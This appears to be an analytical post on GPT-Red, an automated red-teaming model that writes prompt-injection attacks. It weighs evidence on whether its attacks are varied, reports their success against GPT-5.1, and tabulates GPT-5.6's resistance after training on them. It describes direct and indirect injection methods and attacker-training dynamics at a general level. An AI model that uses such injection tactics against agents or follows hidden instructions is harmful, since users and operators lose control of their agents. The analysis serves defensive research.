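The closest thing to a test used an early attacker trained against nine targets. The researchers took the attacks that worked on each target and tried them on the other eight, where they did not always work. They conclude that the attacker had learned to adapt to each target. But an attacker with only one tactic per target would also produce this result, and each developer would learn of only one weakness. The nine targets were also frozen, so the experiment is evidence for using many targets but not for changing them.

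Other details in the paper suggest that attackers still often narrowed to one type of attack. Three of its test sets come from training runs in which the attacker had specialised this way, though the paper doesn't say whether the researchers intended it. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that the model is extremely persistent in refining an attack once it has found one. This persistence helps researchers measure how serious a weakness is, but it doesn't show that the model finds many weaknesses.

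OpenAI still uses people to find a wider range of attacks. According to MIT Technology Review, people can find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and the company sometimes gives GPT-Red a human's attack and asks for all the variations. GPT-Red is also weaker at attacks that use images or need a long conversation, which it has been trained on less.

### GPT-Red's success and its effect on GPT-5.6

There is much stronger evidence that GPT-Red's attacks succeed than that they are varied. OpenAI recreated a 2025 competition in which people attacked AI agents through hidden instructions. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement.

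Part of this gap may come from GPT-Red's access to the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human red teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts, though still not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. The results vary considerably with the test:

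| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the conversation itself | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the recreated competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| A selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% succeeded, compared with over 90% against GPT-5 |
| Strong attacks and types of task left out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
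| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | The model resisted all of them |

The first figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, that version also failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

The fourth row best shows how GPT-5.6 handles new attacks, because OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. The last row offers limited reassurance, because people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt them to it.

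None of these tests compares GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to this comparison, targets trained against an attacker that was also learning became more robust, and did so faster, than targets trained against fixed attackers. This supports training the attacker alongside the target, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from varied attacks and how much from strong ones.

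### Whether a changing target causes variety

Old attacks earn less reward as the target changes, but the attacker can still use one tactic at a time. Suppose three tactics succeed 90%, 50% and 30% of the time. The attacker settles on the first until the target learns to resist it, then moves to the second, and later to the third. The developer collects all three over the whole run, although the attacker was using only one at almost every point.

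GPT-Red's training partly fits this pattern. Wallace and colleagues saw attackers find a strategy, lose it when the target adapted, and move on to another. Later attackers were generally better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the target, so they had not simply forgotten how to beat the old ones. However, a single powerful new tactic that worked on all the old targets could also explain this result.

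The target also has to learn to resist the tactic, not just its wording. If it refuses only close copies, the attacker can keep using the same tactic with small changes. This may be why attacks still narrowed in Tava's studies, where each target update was small, and why the changing target seemed only to delay the narrowing. Yun and colleagues trained their targets on all the attacks collected so far and restarted the attacker each time, which pushes the attacker away from old tactics much more strongly.

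Training against several targets at once can reward variety more directly. Suppose the attacker faces two targets equally often. Tactic A always works on the first and never on the second, while tactic B does the reverse. An attacker that uses only A succeeds half the time, but one that tests which target it faces and then chooses the right tactic succeeds every time, so a reward for success alone favours keeping both. If tactic C always works on both targets, however, the attacker can drop A and B without losing any reward. The targets' weaknesses therefore have to differ for this to encourage variety, which agrees with OpenAI's experience that targets robust to different attacks were especially helpful.

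### What GPT-Red's scale leaves unexplained

Unlike the attackers in earlier studies, GPT-Red began as a frontier model and could test its drafts before submitting one. It also trained on far more scenarios with far more computing power. Wallace and colleagues show that testing drafts and training the attacker each make its attacks more successful, but no published experiment shows which of these differences, if any, keeps the attacks varied.

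In Song and colleagues' experiments with CoFiBreak, larger attackers succeeded more often but wrote less varied attacks under the same reward, so greater ability alone is not an obvious explanation for varied attacks. A stronger model may know more tactics, but it can also become better at refining whichever one works first.

A useful experiment would give several attackers the same starting model, scenarios and computing budget. Some would face a single frozen target, others a single changing target, and others a group of targets, with and without a novelty bonus in each case. The researchers would then count the distinct tactics that worked on each target, comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes. OpenAI could run this experiment at GPT-Red's scale, but outsiders can't test GPT-Red because the company does not plan to release it.
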